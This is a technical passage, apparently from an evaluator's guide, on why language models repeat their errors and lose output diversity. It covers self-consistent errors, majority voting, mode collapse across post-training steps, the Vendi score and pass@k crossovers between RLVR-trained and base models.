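Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting wrong answers. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition, because when all samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is about as low as it can be, and a right answer can at best tie with it.

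The results for other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that they fail. The score of a small classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on the science questions. It still detected many of the errors, but self-consistent ones were harder to tell from right answers, even using the model's activations.

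The low temperature and the small number of samples probably make the errors look more consistent than they are. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and at temperature 1 the model picks a particular wrong token 80% of the time and the right one 20%. Temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 94% and 6%. The chance that 15 samples are all wrong rises from 3.5% to 40%. Even at temperature 0.5, 50 samples would have a 95% chance of including the right answer at least once.

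Repeated errors also occur at higher temperatures and with more samples. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), members of a graduate course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. One of their tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, even though people wrote their own prompts. In a smaller check with ten samples for each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

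Some of this consistency depends on how the options are arranged rather than on the science. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of 48 questions. An evaluator using a multiple-choice test should shuffle the options before concluding that a model keeps choosing the same idea rather than the same letter.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines factual errors to which instruction-tuned models had assigned an average token probability of at least 95%. In ten new samples at temperature 0.7, the models repeated 68.4% of these errors identically. That figure covers only the errors the models were surest of, which made up 2.5% to 9.3% of all answers. Base models made far fewer such errors, which suggests that post-training contributes to them.

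Reasoning can also make errors more repetitive. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same, and drew eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6. Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. The index also rose on problems that both modes often got wrong, so the increase was not just because reasoning left only the hardest problems unsolved. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most samples failed from 37% to 14% on average. It therefore left fewer failures to filter, though resampling was less likely to fix those that remained.

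### When agreement misleads

When a model makes a self-consistent error, the samples contain no right answer to pick, and their agreement makes the wrong one look sound. Fifty matching answers from one model show what it usually produces for that prompt. They aren't independent evidence that the answer is right, because they would match just as well if it were wrong.

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, majority voting makes a right answer less likely. Suppose the right answer has a 30% chance, one wrong answer has 50%, and others share the rest. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but the majority answer of 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B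 and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by a few points because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. Even where Llama's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

The right answer to these questions is often among the 64 samples, so someone who recognizes it on sight doesn't need the vote, but someone who relies on agreement will pick the popular mistake and stop looking. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't help much. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

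Ding found that agreement among samples correlated weakly with correctness for every model and test. Ending sampling once a consensus had formed cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate of the majority answer.

### Thousands of ideas, mostly duplicates

Repetition also limits filtering when there is no single right answer. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven research topics so that they could pick out the few best. They converted each idea into a numerical representation of its meaning and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates, and the rate of new ideas kept falling as the pool grew.

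The model repeated itself even though each prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas and asked it to avoid them. Each prompt also included ten randomly selected related papers, which should have added variety. The exact count depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose by inspecting pairs of ideas. Some ideas above the threshold may still differ in ways that matter to an expert.

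The model's ideas were repetitive, but expert reviewers rated the best of them as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. Someone filtering the 4,000 samples would have had about 200 different ideas to choose from. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found that model-generated product ideas were less diverse than human ones, but that generating more of them steadily covered more of the possible ideas.

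### Find out why the answer repeats

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it lacks a fact, learned a common misconception from its training data, or misread the prompt. The scorer may also have marked a correct answer wrong. Tan and colleagues left open what causes self-consistent errors, so an evaluator has to investigate each case. The evaluator should check the scorer and the prompt first, since a fault in either can make a capable model look incapable.

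If a scorer rejects a right answer that the model gives every time, the results look exactly like a self-consistent error, even though the true p could be close to 1. The evaluator can check for this by asking an expert to judge the largest group of answers without seeing the official one, and by running the scorer on a known solution written in the model's usual format. Such faults are not rare. Brown and colleagues found programming tests that rejected correct programs, and Ding found a GPQA question on which models consistently disagreed with an official answer that may be wrong.

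When a model misreads the prompt, its most common wrong answer is often a good answer to a different question. If a task asks for an area in square feet and every answer is correct in square meters, the wording probably needs fixing. Rephrasing the task shows whether the error depends on the wording.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B repeat their errors on factual questions when the wording, instructions and sampling settings change but no hints are added. With ten paraphrases, the models answered at least one variant correctly for 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. For 36%, they answered every variant wrongly and without any sign of doubt. Using thirty paraphrases instead of ten changed the classification of few questions.

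The 62% can't be attributed to wording alone, because each paraphrase also gives the model another attempt. On questions the model solved with at least one paraphrase, its typical success rate across all thirty was only 13% to 17%. An evaluator should therefore draw the same number of samples from the original prompt. If the model solves as many questions that way, it only needed more attempts.

Missing knowledge usually produces guesses that change from sample to sample, but a model can also repeat the same guess. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share of errors that stayed wrong and confident under every variant of the prompt fell from 36% to 4%, mostly because the models expressed uncertainty instead. This suggests that the models lacked the facts and had been guessing. Kim and colleagues call errors that survive every rephrasing "confabulations",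 while Farquhar and colleagues use the word for guesses that change between samples, so results under that name are not always comparable.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) attributes errors that persist across prompts to misconceptions, which come from false or partial information in the training data. If the model keeps its answer when the prompt allows it to decline, the evaluator can search for the same mistake in published sources. The evaluator can also put the correct fact in the prompt. If the model then solves the task, the original failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task, because a user could also look up the fact and supply it.

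A model sometimes gets a question wrong even when it can recall the facts needed to answer it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on comparisons and asked about the two underlying facts separately. When the model got both facts right, it still got 19.0% of the comparisons wrong at low reasoning effort, but only 2.6% at high effort. An evaluator should therefore test the parts of a task separately and let the model reason for longer before attributing errors to missing knowledge.

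More samples don't always bring out what a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases where a model's internal scoring identifies the right answer perfectly, but the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. Such a failure supports an inability argument less than missing knowledge would, especially if the weights are public, because a user might find another way to extract the answer.

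## Find where training narrowed the outputs

A model may repeat an answer because training concentrated probability on it. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode of a distribution, its most likely value. It mostly happens in post-training, which usually has several steps. An evaluator who can sample from the model before and after each step can find which step reduced the variety of answers, and can check whether it removed right answers or only wrong ones.

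### How each training step concentrates probability

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training makes the examples as probable as possible, so a model that learned them perfectly would give each kind of answer as often as it appears in the examples. If nine in ten examples solve a problem with algebra and one uses a diagram, that model would use algebra nine times in ten and a diagram once. Examples written by only one or two other models can therefore leave the trained model with little variety in its answers.

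Imitation doesn't always narrow a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied the collision probability C, the chance that two answers to one prompt match. They proved that

|C(model) − C(examples)| ≤ √KL(examples ‖ model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q), measures how far a distribution q is from p. It is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over answers y drawn from p, and it is 0 when the two distributions are the same. A model that fits its examples closely must therefore produce answers about as varied as those examples. Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough examples, all four came close to the human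 rate.

The next step often uses human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the reward of the model's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model but aims at the same solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing reward alone unavoidably makes the distribution collapse, since the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answers. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

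average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let r(y) be the reward of answer y. At the best solution, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer, because otherwise moving some probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. For any two answers A and B, this gives

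π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The exponential turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers that start out equally likely but have rewards that differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward answer ends up e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other.

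A stronger penalty preserves more variety, including more bad answers. Keeping two good answers of different quality requires a precise setting. In another of their examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the starting model gives the lower-scoring answer 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.13. At β = 0.01, the formula makes the higher-scoring answer about ten billion times as likely. Training usually stops before it reaches this solution, so real models are less extreme.

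The raters' tastes can reduce variety further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they tend to choose the more typical of two equally good answers. They model the reward as

r(y) = true quality of y + α ln π₀(y)

where the base model's probability π₀(y) stands in for how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution above gives, for two answers of equal quality,

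π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B))^(1 + α/β)

An exponent of 2 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. With an exponent of 5, two equally good jokes that start at 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. On average, raters scored the more typical answer as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Some of this effect could be a preference for better answers, since correctness is only one part of quality and typical text may also be clearer. Outputs can also collapse without this bias, because any small difference in reward is enough.

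In RLVR, a program typically gives every right answer the same reward. The exponential then equals 1 for any two right answers, so their ratio doesn't change, whatever the value of β. Suppose a model gives a common right answer 30% of the time, a rare right answer 2% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes all the wrong answers, the right ones end up at 94% and 6%. The outputs are less varied, but the rare answer is about three times as likely as before.

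Real training can do worse than this. It samples a limited number of answers to each problem and can't directly reinforce a right answer that isn't sampled. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same right answer gets the same reward as one that gives several, so the reward doesn't encourage keeping the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. If training makes rare right answers rarer, the trained model can score lower than its base model at large k.

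Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found early evidence of narrowing in 2023 by comparing models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF. According to Skobelev and colleagues' account of the results, RLHF made summaries less diverse, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but didn't meaningfully change diversity when models followed general instructions. A comparison that starts from a fine-tuned model can't show how much diversity the fine-tuning removed. To measure that, researchers need the base model and every version after it.

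### The Vendi score

Comparing these versions requires a measure of variety. Friedman and Dieng proposed one in *The Vendi Score* (2022), which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. To apply it to K answers, an embedding model first converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The evaluator puts the similarities of all pairs into a K × K matrix, divides it by K and finds its eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1. Then

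Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

A set of sixteen answers scores 1 if they are all identical and 16 if they are all unrelated. It scores 2 if the answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between groups. If one group has twelve answers and the other has four, the score is 1.75, because the smaller group adds less variety.

When every pair of samples is either identical or unrelated, the eigenvalues are the shares of samples in each group, so the Vendi score is e raised to the power of the semantic entropy. For Mixed, the task on which a model gave one wrong answer thirty times and twenty others once each, the Vendi score would be 6.5, even though there were 21 different answers.

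### Thirteen versions of one model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. All 13 come from the same base model. The Think line learns to reason in writing before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested the model after each step. The other six versions, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

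The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including math, programming, summaries, stories and questions about values. They removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure of semantic diversity is the average dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers to a prompt. The table shows how each step changed this measure, as a percentage of the base model's value.

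| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. Sampling below the base model's recommended temperature of 1.0 doesn't explain the drop, since the change of settings reduced the base model's dissimilarity by only 11%.

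The Think line lost most of its variety when it was fine-tuned to imitate 2.3 million worked answers, all from two other models. The Instruct line was fine-tuned on examples from more sources and ended this stage with more variety. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and raised variety from 38% of the base model's value to 62%. DPO then removed most of that gain. This is consistent with the idea that training on a narrow set of examples narrows a model's outputs, but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of examples also differed in content and format.

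The RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% of first attempts right on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, so reinforcement learning had not changed them much. Their 93% is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning hardly affects variety. When the developers applied it to the Instruct model, which had already been through the earlier steps, dissimilarity on GSM8K fell by a further 37% of the base model's value.

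Karouzos and colleagues also turned off the Think models' written reasoning to test whether it caused the repetition. They conclude that variety did not recover on any task. Their figures support this for math, but on summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's dissimilarity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, so much of the added variety may be of little use.

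### Less variety doesn't always lower pass@k

The next table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on five tasks. MATH-Geometry is the geometry part of MATH, MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions.

| | Vendi score | First attempt correct | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.1 → 1.5 | 56% → 80% | 94.8% → 95.2% |
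| MATH-Geometry | 2.4 → 1.7 | 20.5% → 42.6% | 50.3% → 63.3% |
| HumanEval | 2.5 → 1.6 | 1.6% → 81.2% | 14.0% → 98.2% |
| MBPP | 2.8 → 1.5 | 23.9% → 37.8% | 54.0% → 53.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 3.8 → 1.7 | 10.0% → 8.1% | 28.5% → 19.6% |

Variety fell on all five tasks, but pass@16 rose sharply on two, barely changed on two and fell on one. On GSM8K, every model in the study solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts. Training made the models more reliable there without changing which problems a user with a perfect filter could solve.

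Pass@k depends only on the probability of a right answer, while diversity measures also count wrong ones. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest over many mistakes, raising that 30% to 90% makes it both less varied and more useful. On TruthfulQA, the probability went to wrong answers instead. The first-attempt score fell by two percentage points, while pass@16 fell by nine. An evaluator who looked only at first attempts would have missed most of the loss to a user who can filter.

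Karouzos and colleagues measured dissimilarity over all 16 answers and over only the right ones, to separate the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among right ones. On GSM8K, dissimilarity over all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model. Among right answers it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the loss therefore remains without the wrong answers. The researchers report that more than 80% remains on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable rules, but less than 10% on HumanEval, where most of the base model's variety came from programs that didn't work.

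This split is approximate because the second measurement needs at least two right answers to a prompt. A weak base model manages that mostly on easy prompts, so the two models are compared on somewhat different problems.

Narrowing among right answers matters to a user who needs a particular kind of answer, such as a dinner recipe that uses only what is in the kitchen, even though it does not by itself lower pass@k. For stories, Karouzos and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred the final models' output to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The final models are therefore better for getting one good story, but a user looking for an unusual plot may have to draw many more samples from them.

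On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reversal to Think repeating its solutions. The difference at 16 attempts is only about four of the 164 problems, so it is weak evidence.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Open-ended requests have no single right answer, so researchers measure how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 real user requests to 25 models and drew 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the answers was above 0.8. Answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In the paper's best-known example, the models' 1,250 metaphors about time formed two visible clusters,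 a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the comparison with unrelated requests sets too low a baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, and are often similar in length. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

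Schaeffer and colleagues made this comparison using answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. When a language model sorted the answers by their main idea, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them were above 0.8. When a clustering program sorted the answers' embeddings, pairs from different clusters had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% were above 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

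Some of the effect remained. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs from the same model and request scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues now describe the scores for unrelated requests as a reference for scale rather than a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model list what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add to more than 100%. In the original researchers' data, 90.2% of answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rarer ones, rather than two main clusters. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer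 and colleagues tried.

Less common answers matter to someone who filters, and at the average rate in the new data, 50 samples would include about ten answers without a river. But many of those answers came from five models that often responded with a list of metaphors, so a user of another model might find far fewer alternatives. A model could have an average similarity of 0.8 whether it only rephrases one idea or has a favorite idea and many rare ones, so that average can't show how many alternatives a user would find.

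Poems show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but each also produced at least 9,800 different pairs of rhyming words. The most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of human poems. The comparison is rough because the human collection is much smaller and consists of published work.

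Neither side of the Hivemind dispute has a matched set of human answers. People also compare time to a river, and without knowing how often they do, nobody can say whether the models are unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Skobelev and colleagues did have human data for their tasks. Most of the models they tested gave more repetitive survey answers than people did, but on programming problems some models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did.

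The high similarity between different ideas also lowers the Vendi score. Sixteen answers that all expressed different ideas would score only 3.9 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7. Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model, so this figure doesn't translate directly to their results, but a score of 1.8 still doesn't mean that a model has fewer than two ideas. The fall from 3.4 to 1.8 is more informative because the same measure produced both numbers.

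### Match the measure to the question

No single measure of variety answers every question an evaluator might have.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Would more samples solve the task? | pass@k from scored samples |
| After many failures, how likely is a new answer? | Share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once, after grouping by meaning |
| How often would a user get the same answer again? | Collision probability |
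| Are there rare alternatives? | Number of groups, or a low-order Vendi score |
| Did a training step narrow the outputs? | Average dissimilarity or Vendi score, with the same prompts and settings before and after |
| Does the model know several right approaches? | Variety among right answers only |
| Is the model less varied than people? | Its collision probability divided by that of human answers to the same prompts |

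*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores with different orders, where the ordinary score has order 1. Low orders give more weight to rare answers, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. If different answers count as unrelated, Mixed scores about 19 at order 0.1, 6.5 at order 1 and 1.7 at infinite order. The low orders are more useful to someone who can recognize a rare good answer, and the high orders to someone who will take the first plausible answer.

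Measures of wording can be misleading because stories can become more similar even as their language becomes more varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that, over the course of training, the Think line's score for distinct words and phrases in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic dissimilarity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

For programs, comparing structure is more informative than comparing wording or general-purpose embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues compared working programs by their syntax trees, which ignore details such as layout. On MBPP, dissimilarity among working programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the final Think model. Programs with different structures can still use the same algorithm, so an expert should read a few before counting them as separate approaches.

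An evaluator should test a similarity threshold on answers to the task before relying on it. An expert can label pairs of answers as the same idea or different ideas, and the evaluator can then check how often the threshold gives the same result.

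## Compare the trained model with its base model

A model can lose variety and still solve as many problems as before, which is mostly what happened with the Olmo 3 models at 16 samples per problem. But with hundreds of samples per problem, some models trained with RLVR solve fewer problems than their base models, even though they do much better on the first attempt. The crossover is the number of samples at which the base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's.

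### How RLVR changes a model

In RLVR, the model answers each training problem several times, and the checking program scores each answer 1 or 0. For math, it compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which gives every answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

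Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At p = 0.02 this happens 85% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new methods therefore provide no training signal. Training on other problems still changes the same network, which can make these problems easier or harder.

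Without such side effects, there would be no crossover. When every right answer earns the same reward, the ideal solution under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor on every problem. This raises every p between 0 and 1, so pass@k rises at every k.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has fifty easy problems and fifty hard ones. The base model has p = 0.5 on the easy problems and p = 0.02 on the hard ones. The trained model has p = 0.9 on the easy problems, 0.1 on ten of the hard ones and 0 on the other forty.

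| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 46% |
| 5 | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| 6 | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 64% | 58% |
| 64 | 86% | 60% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 60% |

With one sample per problem, the trained model scores 20 points higher than the base model. The base model overtakes it at k = 6 samples. If a user can draw and check 256 answers per problem, the trained model solves 40 fewer problems than the base model.

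Training left the average p on the hard problems at 0.02. If all fifty had stayed at 0.02, the trained model would lead at every k. It falls behind because training distributed the same total unevenly. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.1 on ten problems hardly helps at 256 samples, because the base model would almost certainly solve each of them anyway. Lowering p from 0.02 to 0 on the other forty makes them unsolvable with any number of samples.

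### The evidence for a crossover

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in math, programming and visual reasoning. For math, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They also tested two RLVR models known for strong results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The starting models for programming and visual reasoning weren't strictly base models, because they had already been instruction-tuned or distilled.

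Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long in most tests. The researchers drew 128 samples per problem on most of the larger math benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but ended up behind.

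Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and kept 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
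| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 with little loss in pass@256. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems. On the test problems, it rose by only 3.2 points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, a loss that outweighs the gain for anyone who can filter the outputs.

RLVR doesn't always cause the loss at this scale. Yue and colleagues tried six RLVR algorithms, and the models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. Adding a KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its base, left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

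The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a list of about fifty programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve.

Raising the temperature doesn't recover the lost problems. Yue and colleagues raised it for the trained model until its outputs were as random, token by token, as the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

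They conclude that RLVR makes a model use its existing methods more reliably without teaching it new ones. Part of their evidence, checked on only two AIME problems, is that the base model assigns a high probability per token to the trained model's answers. But a solution made of likely tokens can still be very unlikely as a whole, so this result does not show how many samples the base model would need to find it.

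### Lucky guesses

In math, a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such luck inflates the base models' scores at large k. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, is estimated in the same way as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if both the chain of thought (the written reasoning) and the final answer are correct.

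The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it. There were too many solutions for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times. The researchers confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up in ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K up to k = 1,024. The base model could not have memorized the 2025 problems because they were released after its training data ended.

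On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a smaller competition set, the trained model had a much smaller advantage, because the base model soon produced sound solutions too. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap, the trained model showed no improvement even by the stricter measure.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of samples with sound reasoning, and suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. In a large group, the average score is m = cα + (1 − c)β and the standard deviation is s = √(m(1 − m)). The average advantages are

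sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/s

faulty reasoning: −c(α − β)/s

With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to about +1.0 and −0.4, so training favors sound reasoning even though the program doesn't check the reasoning. The argument applies only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which excludes problems the model never solves.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked solutions by hand. On GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after excluding problems that the model could get right without any reasoning, they found sound solutions to five of six problems from the base model and four of six from the trained model. They also note that the curves still crossed in programming, where passing every test by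 luck is nearly impossible.

These checks show that the base model's rare successes are often real, but a dozen AIME problems are too few to show how much luck adds at k = 1,024. Wen and colleagues check far more solutions, but they use a less reliable judge and include only one trained model in the main comparison. Luck probably explains part of the crossover on AIME and little of it on GSM8K.

The right measure depends on how the user checks answers. Someone who can test an answer directly doesn't care how the model reached it, so ordinary pass@k is the right ceiling. Someone who judges an answer by following its steps would reject a lucky guess, which pass@k counts as a success.

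### Noise and token limits

The two models' pass@k curves can cross by chance. Estimates at neighboring values of k come from the same samples, so if the base model is ahead by chance at k = 100, it will usually still be ahead at k = 128. Separate error bars at each k don't account for this. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) calculates the difference between the two models on each problem, then reweights the problems at random thousands of times to see how far the whole difference curve could move by chance. A crossover counts only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

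Yang retested nine public RLVR models on 1,000 math problems, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. For all four, the base model overtook the trained model between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7B model's crossover was statistically significant, and it lost significance after a correction for the number of models tested. At k = 128, the 7B, 14B and 32B base models were ahead by only 1.7 to 2.5 points. The crossovers may still be real, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a two-point loss.

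The token limit can create a crossover or hide one. Models that run out of tokens before they reach an answer fail the problem, and base models tend to run out more often. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model, and found no crossover at a limit of 8,000 tokens. Its starting model hit that limit in 31% of samples, and DeepScaleR in 12%. At 32,000 tokens, those shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and a clear crossover appeared. Part of DeepScaleR's advantage at the shorter limit came from finishing within it more often.

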